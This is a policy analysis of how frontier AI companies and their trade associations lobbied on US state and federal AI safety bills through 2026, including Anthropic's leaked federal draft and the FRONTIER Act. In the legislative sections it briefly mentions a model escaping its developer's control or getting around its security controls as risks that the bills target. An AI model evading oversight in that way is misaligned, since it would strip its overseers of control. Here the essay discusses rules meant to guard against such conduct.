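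By mid-2026 members of Congress were proposing to combine federal safety rules with preemption of state laws. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

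On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). CFO Dive reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after a written finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, down from 15 days in the draft, and the largest would be listed in a public register, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic revealed something of its position by drafting an alternative, but the developers' positions on the bill are otherwise unknown.

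### Anthropic's federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if the department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

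Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. As in Massachusetts, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

The draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and of the Massachusetts provision, which it was still supporting. Anthropic had always said that it preferred a federal standard, and the draft, unlike the 2025 moratorium, would replace state laws with federal duties. Even so, it went further towards preemption than most readers would have expected from the company's public statements about state laws.

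The draft angered safety campaigners. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts, said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it set no standards for evaluators and made it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock, who also criticized the Great American AI Act's preemption, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

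Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. This did not mean that it accepted the other criticisms. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that a company long seen as the safety-minded developer was now on the defensive. The backlash fell on Anthropic alone because it had written the draft itself and no association's name was on it.

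### Anthropic's departure from an association

A month before the leak, Anthropic left ITI over export controls on AI chips. These controls restrict who can buy chips and do not require developers to manage their models' risks, so they are not AI safety laws in the sense used for the state bills. But the dispute is the clearest public break between a frontier developer and its association.

On 3 September 2026 ITI asked the House and Senate armed services committees to remove three bills from the annual defence bill, as Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review certain chip exports before the government licensed them. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI said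 the bills would damage American dominance in global markets. Anthropic supported all three bills and left ITI.

ITI replied that Anthropic had left because of the "broad consensus position" of its members, and that they were "aligned" against the bills. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia were members. An association can evidently claim a consensus while at least one well-known member disagrees, so ITI's statement does not establish what Google or OpenAI thought, though either could publicly contradict it if they disagree.

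### Memberships and positions compared

Association membership changes, so each date below applies only to the members listed beside it. Other developers may have belonged as well.

| Association | Technology companies known to be members | When |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI | August 2024 |
| CCIA | Amazon, Google, Meta | 2025 |
| Tech:NYC | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 2025 |
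| AI Alliance | Meta | 2025 |
| ITI | Google, Nvidia, OpenAI; Anthropic until it left | September 2026 |
| NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, SIIA, Massachusetts High Technology Council | Unknown | |

The final table lists only positions that companies took themselves, not positions inferred from those of their associations. A company marked "Unknown" may still have written to legislators or spoken to them privately.

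| Law or proposal | Associations | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | TechNet opposed | No public position, then opposed | Support if amended, then cautious approval | Oppose unless amended | Registered "concerns", lobbied against | Neutral |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Unknown | Opposed | Supported | Unknown | Mildly favourable after it passed | Unknown |
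| New York RAISE Act (mid-2025) | CCIA, Tech:NYC and AI Alliance opposed | Unknown | Critical | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Preemption of state laws (2025) | CCIA, TechNet and INCOMPAS supported | Supported | Opposed | Supported | Supported | Unknown |
| Illinois SB 3444, on liability (2026) | Unknown | Supported | Opposed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed; TechNet objected to audits | Supported | Supported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
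| Massachusetts evaluations (2026) | High Technology Council wanted them dropped or revised; CCIA and SIIA opposed earlier audit proposals | Opposed | Supported | Opposed, according to The Information | Unknown | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; drafted its own bill | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chip export bills (2026) | ITI opposed | Unknown | Supported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

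## Does the AI record fit shielding?

The AI record mostly doesn't fit shielding. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all opposed AI safety laws in their own names, which a company trying to avoid blame would normally leave to its association. A few episodes look more like shielding. While TechNet was fighting California's SB 1047, OpenAI took no public position until August 2024 and Microsoft called itself neutral. Google and Meta took no known position on New York's RAISE Act while several of their associations tried to stop it. How suspicious this looks depends partly on what the companies stood to lose by speaking up.

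### What developers have to fear

Toenshoff's theory is about companies whose customers can punish them by switching to a competitor. OpenAI fits best, because it sells ChatGPT to the public and a subscriber can move to another chatbot in minutes. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertisers, and people who leave Instagram lose touch with friends there. Microsoft and Anthropic depend more on business customers. If fear of consumers explained the developers' behaviour, OpenAI should be the most careful of the five, but it has been one of the most outspoken. That doesn't fit the theory, although five companies are too few to test it.

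Customers also have to notice the lobbying. AI safety laws seem to be popular. Polls showed that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, according to the San Francisco Public Press. But that figure may depend heavily on how pollsters described the bill, and people can support a bill without following who lobbied against it. Legislators received only 79 letters about the original version, 73 of them in favour. The supporters included safety groups, start-ups and AI experts, who were probably paying attention already. Nobody seems to have surveyed ChatGPT's users on whether they know what OpenAI lobbies for, or repeated Toenshoff's airline experiment with AI companies.

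Employees may matter more, since those who work on safety can easily find jobs at a competitor. In 2024 a researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety seemed "broadly supportive" of SB 1047 and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter", which had asked for extensive changes to the bill. One person's impression of their colleagues is weak evidence, but it suggests that a letter in a developer's own name can irritate the staff it most needs to keep.

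Investors are also becoming more important. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But investors may well approve of lobbying against a costly law, so their growing importance gives the companies only a weak reason to hide such lobbying.

An association also gives frontier developers less cover than it gives most companies, because AI safety laws apply to so few companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, said the bill covered only a "handful of companies". When TechNet opposes a bill like that, people will first suspect the members that train frontier models.

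### OpenAI

Lovely wrote in August 2024 that some companies were letting trade associations speak for them, but he didn't name the companies. OpenAI, the obvious candidate, publicly opposed SB 1047 the day before the article's date, and Lovely updated the text to say so.

OpenAI's silence, while it lasted, was consistent with shielding, but also with being undecided or waiting to see the final bill. OpenAI took its objections directly to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, so it did not need TechNet to convey them. It may still have preferred that newspapers name TechNet instead of OpenAI.

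Like Volkswagen on Euro 7, OpenAI was quiet at first and openly opposed the bill later, when more was at stake. It may have decided in August that defeating the bill was worth some bad publicity, so its opposition that month doesn't rule out that it was avoiding blame earlier.

OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence, and most of it counts against shielding. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) sent the state a letter under its own name. In it, OpenAI recommended that California avoid duplicating the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which the company had just said it would sign. That same month, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

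Then, in April 2026, OpenAI backed the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* quotes the testimony of OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A company would probably be more tempted to leave this position to an association than almost any other, but OpenAI sent a named employee to argue for it.

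OpenAI does have some distance from one well-funded campaign. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a backer of Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million that publicly attacked one of the RAISE Act's authors. OpenAI can say that the money is Brockman's and not the company's, but this deniability is weak because Brockman's name is public and journalists usually mention where he works.

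Nobody outside the two organizations knows what OpenAI told TechNet in 2024, or whether it asked TechNet for anything. OpenAI's view of the RAISE Act in mid-2025 is also unclear. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when TechCrunch asked them about the bill for *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*.

### Google and Meta

The RAISE Act is the closest thing to shielding in the AI record. The bill was popular, but four groups that had Google or Meta as members opposed it: Tech:NYC and CCIA (both companies), the Chamber of Progress (Google), and the AI Alliance (Meta). CCIA and the Chamber of Progress also signed a joint letter against it, published in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have said anything about the bill.

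Their failure to answer TechCrunch adds little to this, because the article came out the day after the legislature passed the bill and companies often miss reporters' deadlines.

The main problem with the shielding explanation is that Google and Meta had openly fought SB 1047 a year earlier, although that bill was popular too. Perhaps they learned from the criticism, as food companies did between the two GMO campaigns. But minutes show why the food companies changed their approach, and no comparable records have emerged from the technology associations.

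Google and Meta also openly supported federal preemption in 2025, which would have overridden the RAISE Act and many other state laws, so anyone following the subject could guess their view of the act. A company might still find it easier to call for one national standard than to attack a popular bill by name, much as Volkswagen found it easier to defend cheap cars than to attack clean air. If so, Google and Meta were choosing their words carefully more than hiding their views.

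Meta's spending is also hard to reconcile with shielding, because a company trying to keep its name out of AI politics would be unlikely to spend heavily on political activity that journalists could trace to it. The San Francisco Public Press, citing Politico, reports that Meta put $65 million into two political action committees that mostly support industry-friendly Californian candidates and oppose AI laws that Meta considers burdensome. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance's advertisements against the RAISE Act cost at most about $25,000. Meta's contribution to the two committees was at least 2,600 times that amount.

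Google is the more plausible candidate of the two. Its positions on the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are unknown, and CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. Google also had a senior role in TechNet. But its silence doesn't track the bills' popularity. It openly opposed SB 1047 and, according to The Information, was among the opponents of the Massachusetts evaluations. To test for shielding, an investigator would need to know what Google's representatives said in these associations' committees, or find comparable bills on which the company spoke when its position was popular.

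### Microsoft

Microsoft is harder to assess because it has said so little. A company might well call itself neutral on SB 1047 either because it was hiding behind an association or because it had no strong view. Lovely does not list Microsoft among TechNet's members, so it isn't clear which association would have been speaking for it.

The RAISE Act is a slightly better case, because Microsoft belonged to Tech:NYC, but that membership alone reveals very little about what Microsoft wanted.

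However, Microsoft openly supported Senator Cruz's framework, so it was evidently willing to be seen supporting light regulation. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, so it could benefit from OpenAI's lobbying without asking an association for anything. Such free-riding would cost Microsoft nothing and require no plan to avoid blame.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has disagreed with other technology companies more openly than the other four have, and in September 2026 it left the trade association ITI over chip exports. Leaving was probably less of a sacrifice than it might seem. Curi reports that the three bills ITI opposed had substantial bipartisan support and the backing of conservative groups such as Heritage Action. The bills would also make it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to obtain advanced chips, so Anthropic could take credit for a position that suited its business.

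SB 1047 is a harder test, because TechNet opposed the bill while Anthropic was a member. Anthropic stated its own view in a public letter, so it was not hiding. Safety groups that had expected it to welcome oversight were disappointed and could blame it directly. But Anthropic isn't known to have criticised TechNet's position or asked the association to drop it. TechNet's campaign may even have helped Anthropic, since a legislator facing industry opposition has more reason to accept amendments from a company that might then support the bill.

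Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, but the San Francisco Public Press found that it had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. Before passing it, legislators cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and dropped the requirement for outside audits. There is no evidence that Anthropic sought these changes, but California's lobbying records don't show what it asked for, and the legislature refused to release Wiener's correspondence with the industry. Anthropic's endorsement doesn't rule out that it sought them, because a company can help weaken a bill and then support the result.

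It is also unknown whether Anthropic still belongs to TechNet. If it was a member when TechNet objected to the Illinois audits, it was helping to fund lobbying against a law it wanted. Many companies do that without shielding, but if Anthropic stayed, it would be fair to ask why it left one association over chips but not another that opposed safety laws.

### Inconsistency is a different charge

The record much better supports the simpler complaint that developers ask for regulation in general and then oppose particular laws. This is Lovely's main argument. He wrote that the companies wanted regulation, "but just not this regulation".

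OpenAI is the clearest example of a company openly contradicting itself. Altman asked for licences, and the company then opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, neither of which required one. OpenAI took all of these positions under its own name. If it had let a trade association oppose the bills instead, there would have been no visible contradiction. Evidence that a company openly contradicted itself on a bill therefore weakens the case that it was hiding its view of that bill.

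A company can also take inconsistent positions without being hypocritical. It may want federal licences but sincerely think that a state law is a bad substitute, or it may change its mind. OpenAI later pushed to toughen a Californian law that it had opposed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill raises a similar question, because it would have overridden state laws like those the company supported in public. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft put into legislative text proposals the company had been making publicly for months. He said Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices because policymakers wanted to see the ideas as a bill, and that it left out some of what the company wanted.

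Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied by this, arguing that lawmakers will treat a bill a company circulates as the company's request. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft read as though Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

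Mowshowitz is right about how lawmakers would read the draft. Even if Cimino's explanation is entirely true, the draft would still have shown them how little Anthropic might accept. But this was private lobbying by one company, with no trade association involved. Still, the public knows about the draft only because someone gave it to Politico, and other developers may have sent Congress proposals that nobody has leaked.

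### Do the innocent explanations hold up?

The explanation developers give most often is that they prefer federal rules to a different law in every state. A company that means this should support a binding federal law when one is proposed. Until 2026 there was little to support, and in 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta backed preempting state laws even though Congress had no strong federal safety rules to replace them. This suggests they cared more at the time about avoiding state laws than getting federal ones.

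That changed in the summer of 2026, when the draft Great American AI Act paired federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would require independent audits.

OpenAI has gone some way towards passing this test. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI's requests included compulsory evaluations before a model's release and prompt written notice if a model got around its security controls. Six days later he told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this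 was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of that kind.

This is limited evidence, because OpenAI supported only parts of the bill, and a national standard would spare it from complying with differing state laws. A company also risks little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass, which is why ExxonMobil's lobbyist described the company's support for a carbon tax as an easy talking point. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Still, OpenAI was at least trying to get something passed, since IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that it was lobbying Congress in private as well as in public.

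OpenAI's support for state laws is a better sign, because states have passed them. It backed the Illinois audits before they became law. On 9 September it also announced support for four California bills, on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors. Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before, so the announcement came too late to affect those two, though OpenAI may have lobbied for them earlier.

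Events may also explain the change in OpenAI's position better than a long-standing preference does. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, describes how the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models through export controls and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Executives at frontier developers told Politico that this improvised regime was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and they wanted formal rules. A company that supports federal regulation in September 2026 for that reason may not have wanted it in 2024.

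The same test is harder to apply to the others:

| Developer | Has it backed a binding federal safety law? | Did it support a state bill once legislators had amended it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Parts of the FRONTIER Act, since September 2026 | Opposed SB 53 in 2025, later asked California to toughen a law it had opposed |
| Google | Not known to have done so | Not known to have dropped its opposition to SB 1047 |
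| Meta | Only Cruz's framework, which favoured light regulation | Called SB 53 a step in the right direction after it passed |
| Microsoft | Only Cruz's framework | Neutral on SB 1047 |
| Anthropic | Wrote its own bill, which critics consider weaker than the FRONTIER Act | Moved from "support if amended" to cautious approval of SB 1047, but stayed formally neutral |

The last column shows whether a company objected only to how a bill was written. Anthropic comes closest to this, because it became more supportive of SB 1047 once legislators had made some of the changes it wanted. On the RAISE Act, Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could harm smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who co-wrote the bill, told TechCrunch that this "misses the mark" because he had designed it not to apply to smaller companies. Clark's objection was probably sincere,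 whether or not he was right, because Anthropic has since backed Illinois and Massachusetts proposals that cover only large developers.

Google's example is less convincing. The amendments to SB 1047 may not have been the ones Google wanted, but a company can also register as "oppose unless amended" because that sounds more reasonable than outright opposition.

OpenAI's letter on SB 53 was mainly about duplicate regulation, which legislators could have fixed by amending the bill to accept compliance with the EU's code. OpenAI wrote the letter in August 2025, before legislators had finished weakening the bill, so we can't tell from the letter alone whether the final version would have satisfied the company.

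Developers could also say they belong to associations for other reasons, such as tax or privacy. That is plausible for Google, Meta and Microsoft, which lobby on many subjects. It is less convincing for OpenAI in 2024, because TechNet had welcomed the company partly for the help it could give on AI regulation. Having other reasons to belong also doesn't explain why none of the five is known to have said publicly that TechNet, CCIA or Tech:NYC did not speak for it on a safety law.

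A member may also lack the influence to change an association's position. Google can hardly claim this about TechNet, because its chief legal officer was among TechNet's leaders in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had less influence, but few other members probably knew more about frontier models, so a committee discussing SB 1047 would presumably have wanted to hear from them.

### The universities in the AI Alliance

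The remaining explanation is that a member doesn't know what its association is doing. The best example in AI lobbying involves universities. On 10 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) sent New York's legislative leaders a letter against the RAISE Act, writing on behalf of the "open source AI community", which it said included academic experts. On 23 November it began running ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field, reporting for The Verge, used Meta's public ad archive to estimate that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

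The alliance's members included Meta, IBM and Intel, as well as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. Field asked these institutions whether they knew they had become part of a campaign against an AI safety law. Only Northeastern responded, and it did not provide a comment before publication.

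The universities may plausibly have been unaware of the campaign, though a university that knew about it and found it embarrassing would also have had good reason not to reply. The alliance runs working groups that catalogue datasets and rank priorities for AI safety research, so an academic department could join for the research and never see a lobbying letter. Field describes the alliance as a non-profit partnered with a trade association, and the letter came from the "AI Alliance Association", so it isn't clear that the universities even belonged to the part that lobbied.

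The universities also had little to gain from defeating the bill, because it exempted them when they carried out academic research, as the AI Alliance acknowledged on its campaign page. Field points out that several of the universities have ties to AI companies. Northeastern, for example, has an agreement with Anthropic that gives 50,000 students and staff access to Claude. But Field does not name Anthropic as an alliance member, so this agreement would not explain why Northeastern might support the advertisements.

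It can be misleading to treat every member of the alliance as an opponent of AI safety laws. New York University is a member, but a centre at its business school published a defence of the Illinois audits in 2026 and criticised New York for dropping similar ones.

Field's questions put the universities on notice, as calls from journalists did the German companies Zinnbauer describes. A university that stayed in the alliance afterwards could no longer say it hadn't known.

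Frontier developers could not credibly have claimed that they didn't know about their trade associations' lobbying. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were all lobbying on SB 1047, the most prominent AI bill in the country, while TechNet opposed it, so their policy staff would have known about TechNet's position. The RAISE Act was aimed at companies like Google and Meta, and TechCrunch had asked them about it six months before the governor signed it, so they knew about the bill even if they did not read every letter that CCIA or Tech:NYC sent.
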